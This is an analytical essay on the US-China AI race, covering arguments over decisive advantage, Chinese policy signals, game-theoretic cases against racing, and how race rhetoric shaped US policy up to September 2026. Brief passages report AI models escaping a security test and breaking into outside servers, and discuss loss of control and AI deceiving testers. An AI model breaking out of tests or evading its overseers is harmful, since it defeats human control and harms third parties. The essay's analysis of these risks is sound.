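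### What would make a small lead decisive

Most leads in technology don't last. An American lead in AI might, mainly because AI could take over AI research. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when that happens, and research then goes ten times as fast. By the time China reaches the same point, American labs have made five years' worth of progress at the old speed. China then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but a six-month gap now matters as much as a five-year gap used to.

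Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who thinks the race is largely a fiction, calls it plausible that AI will eventually let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Amadori and colleagues quote him on this, and also quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That prediction looks doubtful so far, since the leading American companies are still rarely more than a few months apart.

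In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that the acceleration would last. Each improvement in a model has tended to need several times as much computing power as the one before, and chips and electricity would eventually run short. They expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. But in the example above, China's systems do start improving themselves, and China stays six months behind. It catches up only if the leader hits a limit first or if China can copy what the leader has done. The leader might also have time to use its advantage before it hits a limit.

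### Electricity, stealth bombers and the atomic bomb

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that no one gained lasting dominance from the race for electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers spread in much the same way. Alexander thinks a country two years behind in AI would just have slightly worse AI, as America's enemies had slightly worse planes when it invented the stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons were different, because no country could build a slightly worse bomb that destroyed half a city.

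Alexander thinks AI would be like nuclear weapons only if it improved itself so fast that a country six months behind could wake up to find its rival with fusion power and starships. Nobody would have time to check whether such a system still did what its builders wanted, so people who expect this should worry about alignment above all. He complains that many people call AI an ordinary technology when someone raises safety, but treat it as a race America has to win when someone proposes a delay.

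That is a good objection to Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. It works less well against Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who take alignment seriously and expect AI to be extremely powerful. Alexander also says little about the cases in between, where AI might improve enormously over a year or two. That could be slow enough to test it and still fast enough to give the leader an important advantage.

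Even the atomic bomb didn't give the United States lasting dominance, because the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, in 1949. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win an AI race permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who promise victory should tell the public if they mean any of these.

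### How quickly China catches up

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is small. Stanford put the difference in performance at 2.7 percent, a figure Qi cited in September 2026, while Anthropic estimated in May that the gap in time was at least several months. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because a difference of a few percent could take weeks or a year to close.

Comparisons of public models can also miss systems that companies have not released. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones, the real gap is larger than the gap between public models.

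Another way to measure the gap is by how long a Chinese company takes to match a breakthrough. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. It kept the method secret, but the release showed competitors that the idea worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead can help rivals advance too.

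Companies can also copy each other's models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. If a company kept its best system for its own research, rivals would have to steal it or work out the method themselves.

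Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson's examples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead because the work needs huge factories and skills that nobody can learn from a paper. AI depends on those chips, so export controls may preserve an American lead better than secrecy about algorithms would. Yang Jianlei concedes in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("As AI grows stronger, what do we need more?", 2026) that China still relies on others for high-end training chips. The article appeared in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Communist Party periodical, so the admission is stronger evidence than the same claim from an American company that wants tighter controls.

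### From a better model to a stronger country

A better model doesn't automatically make a country more powerful. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting the leading side shut down weapons the other can't repair. Besides a good model, a fleet of drones takes minerals, factories, trained engineers and a way to move everything to the battlefield. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier technologies with many uses and concluded that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

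The United States and China lead in different areas. Bauschard notes that, on available estimates, the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China. Yang counts electricity, a complete range of industries and millions of manufacturing firms among China's strengths, and expects developers to learn from the factories which problems to solve. If AI has to be proven in factories before it changes the balance of power, a lead of a few months in the best model won't make much difference.

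Hacking is the main exception, because an attack can spread without anyone building anything. A large lead in hacking could be very dangerous even if robots and drones improved slowly. But Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to a network, so hackers would struggle to disarm China. An American lead is therefore worth having, but the evidence so far suggests it would be temporary. AI research could still speed up enough to make the lead last, and the history of electricity doesn't rule that out.

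### The case that the race is an American story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He found no support for it in China's public statements or in what was publicly known about the country's investment and how it concentrates its resources.

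Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Groups with inside knowledge and a stake in competition have exaggerated foreign threats before, and AI companies have both. AI companies also want looser regulation, and the race gives them a patriotic reason to ask for it. These interests are a reason to check their claims about China, though the claims may still be true.

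Much official Chinese writing on AI is about ordinary uses. Yang describes AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own, and says people fear being replaced by machines because they understand the technology poorly. In July 2026, Xi Jinping compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A commentary explaining the remark on Qiushi's website, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), covers factories, inspection robots, fair treatment and training for developing countries, but never mentions superintelligence. The state newspaper China Daily has even printed a case for waiting in *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview subtitled "Better slow than sorry" with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

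Still, a government with a secret program might publish the same articles. Public statements are better evidence of what Chinese officials want companies and local governments to do, which is mainly to adopt AI.

### Signs that China is racing after all

Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem increasingly to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That might matter less than it seems, because a company can start self-improvement without having decided how far it should go.

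The Chinese state also wants more than useful chatbots. Yang regrets that the main breakthroughs have come from the West and asks how China can move from following to leading. He wants China to control its own chips and software, and counts on the state's power to concentrate money and people on long, risky research. In April 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed the technology contest between great powers among six threats to China. Trivium China (2026) reports that he thought AI's role in the war on Iran showed how much the technology would affect future wars.

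Some of the evidence that there is no race is now weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that in a real race, governments would invest heavily in the most advanced systems, talent would stop moving between countries and companies wouldn't give their best models away. Since then, the US government has restricted foreign access to some of Anthropic's models. But it has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it were sure that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world.

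China is clearly competing for a strong AI industry, a modern army and independence from American chips. There is much less evidence that its leaders are trying to reach superintelligence first. Americans who say "China won't slow down" often treat China's pursuit of those other goals as proof that it is racing to superintelligence.

### The *Qiushi* article

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an article warning that AI might threaten human survival. The article said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it.

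Readers disagree about how much this matters. Matt Sheehan, who has written about China's AI safety policy for the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) notes that people generally treat what *Qiushi* publishes as political guidance for the Party. jacquesthibs reports that others may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The translation is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean "intelligence burst", a looser term that doesn't necessarily involve AI improving itself out of control. The article doesn't call for slowing down.

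The worry that humans could lose control of AI wasn't new. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people saw loss of control as a real danger. Zhong blamed America's reliance on the market and argued for better governance rather than giving up AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers.

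But Beijing has other fears about AI besides loss of control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen published an essay in September on six risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. A government with that fear may want tight control over what chatbots tell people but still let companies build more powerful ones.

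The November article therefore looks like a stronger statement of an existing worry. It gives Americans some reason to think Chinese leaders would listen to a proposal about extinction risk, but it doesn't show that they would accept one. A government that fears superintelligence has a selfish reason not to race, but it might also decide that it can't leave such a dangerous technology to careless foreigners, which is roughly how Amodei reasons about China.

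### *Against racing to AGI*, premise by premise

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the race argument's claims that someone could build AGI soon and that a hostile state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat.

Alexander is less worried about who wins. He argues that Xi put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler with godlike technology wouldn't fear one and would have enough wealth for everyone. This is too optimistic, because such a ruler would also have no need to please the public, and people have persecuted others over religion or race even when they had nothing to fear from them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more convincing when they accept the threat but dispute whether racing is a good response to it.

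Some people doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage. If AI systems were scored by capability, a country with a score of 30 might dominate one with a score of 15 but not one with a score of 29. The leader therefore has to get far ahead, and its rivals can prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its datacenters. On a common five-level scale of security, AI companies are at about level two or three, and only level five would stop the best state hackers. Theft wouldn't close the whole gap, though, because the thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. An intelligence explosion could put the leader far ahead, but the leader wouldn't have the advantage if it lost control of its AI.

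They reject the premise that a rival is already racing, for the reasons Ó hÉigeartaigh gives. They also think racing increases the danger of slowing down alone, because a rival then believes it has no choice but to race too.

They also dispute the claim that racing does little harm to safety because researchers need powerful models to study. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each model before a stronger one replaces it. Testing also does little good if a country won't stop when a test goes badly. And some dangers need political solutions, not just technical ones, such as an agreement that keeps the loser of a race from starting a war.

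These arguments lead them to revise the scores that supporters of racing would give each outcome. A race between both countries falls from 2 to 1 because it is so dangerous, and racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the advantage may never come. A country's own scores are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but by these numbers it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A self-interested country would need another reason to hold back. They find one in the separate benefits that cooperation could bring, such as shared safety research and protection against terrorists.

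Suppose those benefits raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 4. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. The scores are only rough rankings, so the exact threshold means little, but here too the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back.

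Deterrence is another way to keep a rival from racing. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence, starting with cyberattacks and using missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but might also start a war. A country could bomb the wrong datacenter. As algorithms improve, developers will also need fewer large datacenters, which leaves fewer targets to threaten.

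### How racing could defeat itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the beliefs that make a country want to race are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, rivals have a reason to attack before it is ready. If it can defeat any army, it may also be able to defeat the people who built it, and rushing to build it makes that more likely. And if it can subdue a foreign country, the officials who control it could use it against their own citizens.

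Rendall and colleagues, who develop this argument in an October 2026 paper, aren't sure that war would follow. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late to attack. A nuclear power also seems unlikely to bomb another over a datacenter that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could alarm a government just as much. A crisis might also begin in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

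Aschenbrenner's worry about a dictator with obedient robot soldiers applies to an American government too, whatever China does. Racing also encourages secrecy, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that democracies need time and open debate to pass good laws. By the time Congress understood what a secret project could do, the people running it might already be very hard to restrain.

None of this proves that racing is worse than losing. A government might accept all these dangers if the alternative were a hostile power with the same technology. Some of them would exist even if only the rival raced, because its AI could escape control too. The argument is therefore a much better case against starting a race than a guide to what a country should do once its rival has begun.

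### When a story becomes a race

Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. When one country invests to protect itself, the other sees a threat and invests more, and each can then point to the other's spending as proof that the race is real. Supporters of racing can accept this account and reply that the race is already under way. Xi can't ignore American export controls just because they rest on an exaggerated story. Yang writes that outside pressure tends to spur innovation at home. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Trump, after meeting Xi in September, said he still intended to outpace China.

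Calling the race a myth is not enough to end it, because even if both governments would rather slow down, neither can safely do so for long without verification and a way to penalize cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but admit that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so a treaty that depends on monitoring large datacenters might work only temporarily.

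The race has become real, but that doesn't show that China would refuse to slow down. Before the September meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. China was then responding to an America that wasn't offering to slow down either. It might respond differently to a limit that bound both countries equally, with inspections on both sides.

Rivals can sometimes cooperate without trusting each other. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods of keeping AI under control for the same reason. Unlike a lock, which doesn't make a warhead more powerful, a method that makes AI more obedient can also make it more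 useful to an army. Governments would therefore have to choose what to share, and could start with ways of detecting when a model is deceiving its testers.

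## What the promises and race talk have done to policy

American officials regularly cite the race with China when they cut rules for AI companies or speed up the building of data centers, but that doesn't show that talk of a race made them do it. They may have wanted to do these things anyway and then picked the reason most likely to win support, which in Washington is often China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, lobbyists have reason to mention China even when they don't care about it.

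### How to tell a cause from an excuse

The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden had held American companies back without asking whether China would do the same. R1 gave Sacks a better argument for the repeal, but it can't have caused a decision his party had made six months earlier.

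Private statements are usually better evidence than speeches, except when the speaker is asking for money. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

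People are more convincing when they act on a belief at their own expense. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so when he argues against slowing down, he is also arguing for his own sales. He may be sincere, but we can't tell from what he says. A government that gives up export revenue to hold China back gives better evidence of what it believes.

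### The missile gap and the bomb

Two episodes from the nuclear age show how hard it can be to separate the effect of a belief about a rival from the other causes of an arms build-up.

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead. It still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately.

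The false belief in a missile gap helped start the build-up, but much of the building came after officials knew it was false. By then the Air Force and many members of Congress wanted the missiles, and officials still worried about what the Soviets might build next. So correcting a mistaken belief about China, if Americans hold one, might slow the AI race less than critics hope.

The Manhattan Project began with a more reasonable fear, that Nazi Germany would get the atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb program. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned this, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. In a 1985 essay he wrote that the most common reason his colleagues stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save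 American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

Many of these scientists had come to Los Alamos because of the German threat, but only one left when it disappeared. Inertia was not the only reason the others stayed, since the war with Japan gave the project a new purpose. Still, people who join a race for one reason can easily find others for staying in it. If China announced that it was giving up on superintelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing.

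In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, applied this kind of worry to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes governments fearful and leaves less room to discuss safety or cooperate on it. The rhetoric might also start a race. They suggested presenting AI as a way to solve problems that all countries share, which amounts to replacing the promise of advantage with the promise of abundance.

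There is some evidence for the claim about cooperation. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, though the participant was in a position to know.

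### How the race story reached Washington

An article in Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The article is based on a forthcoming paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so this history comes from critics of the race. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the policy work it describes.

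Technology companies soon began citing competition with China in policy debates that had little to do with superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A photographer captured his notes for the hearing, which included a reply to any proposal to split up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Because he had prepared this argument for use in public, the notes don't establish whether he believed it.

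The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces the same argument through later fights over monopoly and privacy. In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that four antitrust bills would threaten national security. Twelve former senior defense officials then made much the same case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce later cited the race with China to argue against a federal privacy bill.

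None of these bills became law, but the lobbying may not be the reason, since Congress has failed to pass most bills about technology companies, whether or not China was part of the debate. Biden rejected the lobbyists' reasoning in a July 2021 executive order, which said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Their argument was also partly mistaken. The AI Now Institute notes that Beijing was taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent while lobbyists in Washington warned that China would never restrain its own leading companies.

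Companies that sell to the military wanted more spending as well as fewer rules. In 2019 Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, called for an American AI program modeled on the nuclear arms race, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in 2022 Scale won a $249 million contract. Race talk may have helped increase the spending, but the order of events fits equally well with generals noticing that AI had become much more useful.

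### Export controls

Biden's October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are better evidence that the belief changed policy. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had warned about China's progress and recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. WIRED traced much of the later work on the restrictions to a few officials who had known each other at a Georgetown research center and in the White House science office. The controls cost American companies sales, and Nvidia opposed them.

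The officials gave the same reasons in private as in public. In a January 2025 retrospective on Biden's AI policy, Axios wrote that every background conversation with his senior officials had come back to China. According to Transformer, many people in these circles had come to expect that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

Under Trump, officials kept talking about winning the race but loosened the controls on chip exports. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" and said events had effectively proved it wrong. David Sacks took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips widely. The two administrations chose nearly opposite policies largely because they disagreed about whether AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Officials who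 expected one tried to cut off China's chips, and those who didn't were more willing to sell them.

Export controls also don't by themselves make American companies less careful. They are good evidence that the promise of advantage can lead a government to slow a rival down, but not that it made Americans hurry.

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to build AI into many of its systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson quote this alongside his remark that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth openly accepted a danger and gave the race as his reason, in the same statement as the order. He may have had other motives, but few officials have said so plainly that they would trade safety for speed.

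### The campaign against state laws

Lobbyists have invoked competition with China most forcefully when trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The campaign may have influenced him, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

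The next attempt was in Congress, where the House of Representatives passed a budget bill in May 2025 that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Arbel and Tokson collect the arguments for the moratorium. The head of a technology trade group called it important "in the race against China", a lobbyist said differing state rules would slow the country down, and advertisements warned against letting China gain an advantage.

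On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to losing their powers, and child safety campaigners had joined them. Supporters tried and failed that autumn to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By then, California had enacted a safety law for the largest developers.

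Race talk has had the most influence in Washington where a president or a cabinet secretary could act alone, as with the Biden order, the export controls and Hegseth's instructions. It had much less in the Senate, where voters' worries about their children and states' wish to govern themselves weighed against it. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan may show why. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in them, including in the proposals on copyright, and some of a company's audience will stop listening when it uses China to justify training on other people's books.

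### An experiment on public opinion

Survey experiments can test persuasion more directly, because researchers randomly assign the arguments people hear. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They told everyone that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read a nationalist argument, another read a warning about the dangers of an arms race, and a third read an appeal to common humanity. A fourth group read nothing more.

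On average, people weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI even if that made the race worse, and that it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.05, which means many people saw no conflict between them. Those who had read about the dangers of an arms race agreed significantly more with cooperation than with military investment.

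This suggests that opinions on the race are fairly easy to change. But everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had heard that a race was starting, so it can't show how mentioning a race affects opinion. It also didn't test promises of cures or wealth, and it took place four years before ChatGPT. Researchers could learn more by asking about a particular delay, such as a 90-day safety test, and mentioning China to one group, a cure for cancer to another and neither to a third. Even that study would measure the views of the public, which doesn't decide when OpenAI trains its next model.

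### September 2026

In September 2026, several of the people who had made the largest promises about AI asked for its development to slow down. Their request was a rough natural test of how much their words mattered.

The administration had already taken its position. A few days before they spoke, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at an event that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). This version of the advantage promise puts no limit on the value of winning, so it could justify any sacrifice. Isaiah Berlin warned about this kind of reasoning.

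Amodei published his call for pacing on September 12, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day. Their three companies build most of the American models that compete with China's (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support.

Trump answered on September 13 that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that the government could "put guardrails" on AI but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he didn't name (Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

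House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that AI needed some safety measures, but that losing the American edge would be "a national security threat". He told CNN that China would "overlap us" if the government began to regulate (Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He wanted the heads of the companies to meet and work something out.

Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that David Sacks told the companies to stop asking and wrote that, if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to build it. Sacks also accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and said the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

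The next day Trump phoned Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference, and the organizers put the call on the loudspeakers. Trump called the scare a hoax. He said that data centers make people and states rich, and that AI would be the oil of the next 20 to 25 years. Long Yue's *黄仁勋发声* ("Jensen Huang speaks out") also records Huang's argument that forecasts of doom are made up and that scientists who repeat them are being irresponsible. Huang listed failed predictions, such as the claim that AI would soon replace radiologists.

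Amodei, Altman and Huang appeared at a software conference in San Francisco on September 15. Amodei said that businesses had taken up only 5 to 10 percent of the value in existing models, so companies could keep growing even if the models stopped improving. Altman, who had just endorsed pacing, called it dangerous for a company to say it will slow down only if its rivals do. Huang treated safety as an engineering matter and argued that a company that doesn't trust its system should fix it before release, but that the industry shouldn't slow down. Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026) ("Three AI chiefs debate on one stage") adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already spent weeks in private talks about a permanent safety body.

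These are the reasons that each of the people or governments resisting a slowdown gave at the time:

| Who | Stated reason | Abundance or advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 13 | Whoever wins AI wins | Advantage |
| Johnson, September 13 | Losing the edge to China would threaten national security | Advantage |
| Sacks, September 13 | Companies can slow down without the government | Neither |
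| Trump, September 14 | Data centers make states rich, and the danger is a hoax | Abundance, in the form of wealth |
| China's Foreign Ministry, mid-September | AI should develop openly "for good and for all" | Abundance |
| Huang, mid-September | Forecasts of doom are unscientific, and safety is an engineering problem | Neither |

Nobody on the list mentioned cancer. The American politicians talked mainly about China, and when Trump talked about abundance, he meant money for the places that host data centers. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quote a more generous promise from the Chinese ministry's reply to the American calls for a slowdown. That promise was easy for Beijing to make, but it shows that a government can refuse to slow down without claiming that it has to win.

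Trump and Huang also denied that there was much danger. Karl Popper described a utopian who admits that people will suffer but says the future will make up for it. Someone who thinks the risk is zero doesn't need that justification. Wanting the promised benefits may make the danger harder to believe in, but these statements can't show whether that happened to Trump and Huang.

Huang's statements are weak evidence that Nvidia's commercial interests may have influenced his position. In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Between the two statements, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, which could have hurt Nvidia's sales. But Huang could fairly reply that he had always wanted companies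 to hold back products they didn't trust, and had opposed only a general slowdown.

### The accord and the talks with China

Johnson got his meeting on September 29, when the heads of the leading companies came to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Johnson said afterward that the commitments were voluntary. He now cited both the technology's benefits and the country's edge over China, and said the country had to balance them with safety.

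The accord goes further than Trump had seemed likely to accept two weeks earlier, when he was calling the danger a hoax. On paper it includes outside evaluators, which were the first step in Amodei's plan. But it leaves the companies to police themselves and sets no limit on their speed. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

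The same day, while Altman was speaking at an OpenAI event, The New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff some months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organizations' computers. The report is a good reason to doubt self-policing, because a voluntary accord depends on executives listening to such warnings.

Trump also ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Many people want AI tools for medicine but don't want anyone to build superintelligence. If both have the same official name, that distinction is harder to make, and a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban chatbots.

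Talks with China proceeded separately. On September 16, about a week after saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. He and a Chinese vice premier were due to meet in New York that weekend, ahead of Xi Jinping's summit with Trump in Washington on September 24. Bessent's two positions are compatible, because rivals can want to avoid the same accident. A hotline for AI incidents, which came up around Xi's visit, fits this approach because it could let each government warn the other that a system had escaped, without making either of them build more slowly.

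In early October Bessent complained that some people in AI were raising the alarm without offering solutions, which he said wasn't leadership (Jinrongjie's *美财长贝森特批评Anthropic、OpenAI等风险警告* (2026)). That was unfair to Amodei, who had published a plan three weeks before. But Bessent also said he wanted safe development and more cooperation with China, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). His public position had moved some way since September.

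### Why asking wasn't enough

Amodei, Altman and Musk each run a company in the AI race, but they couldn't get Washington to slow it. Amodei had told governments for years that powerful AI could decide which countries dominate the world. When he asked for more time, Trump and Johnson answered with a simpler version of that argument. Company leaders who persuade a government that it must win the race may not be able to slow it later.

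But this explanation credits the companies' promises with a lot of influence. Trump does not usually take his views from Amodei, and American politicians worried about Chinese technology long before they had heard of AGI. The two weeks after the essay were also a poor test of the promises' influence, because one appeal can't undo years of lobbying. The appeal did reach some people, including Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, who called for action to slow development and cited the executives' own words. But the argument also suited him, because he was in opposition shortly before an election.

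Sacks thought the executives were using the government as an excuse. He had a point, because nobody was forcing them to train larger models, and Anthropic later showed that a company could delay training on its own. Altman's remark about not waiting for rivals implies the same. But the companies couldn't bind each other on their own. Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety, and only the government can bring China into an agreement. Trump's refusal therefore explains why there was no common slowdown, but it doesn't excuse a company that continues at full speed.

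Profit explains Huang's position well, but not Amodei's. His company's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies put warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which fits Sacks's suspicion about liability. But limits on speed could reduce the growth those investors were hoping for. His company and OpenAI were both asking for a slowdown while raising money to go faster. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding even as Altman put off its share sale over safety.

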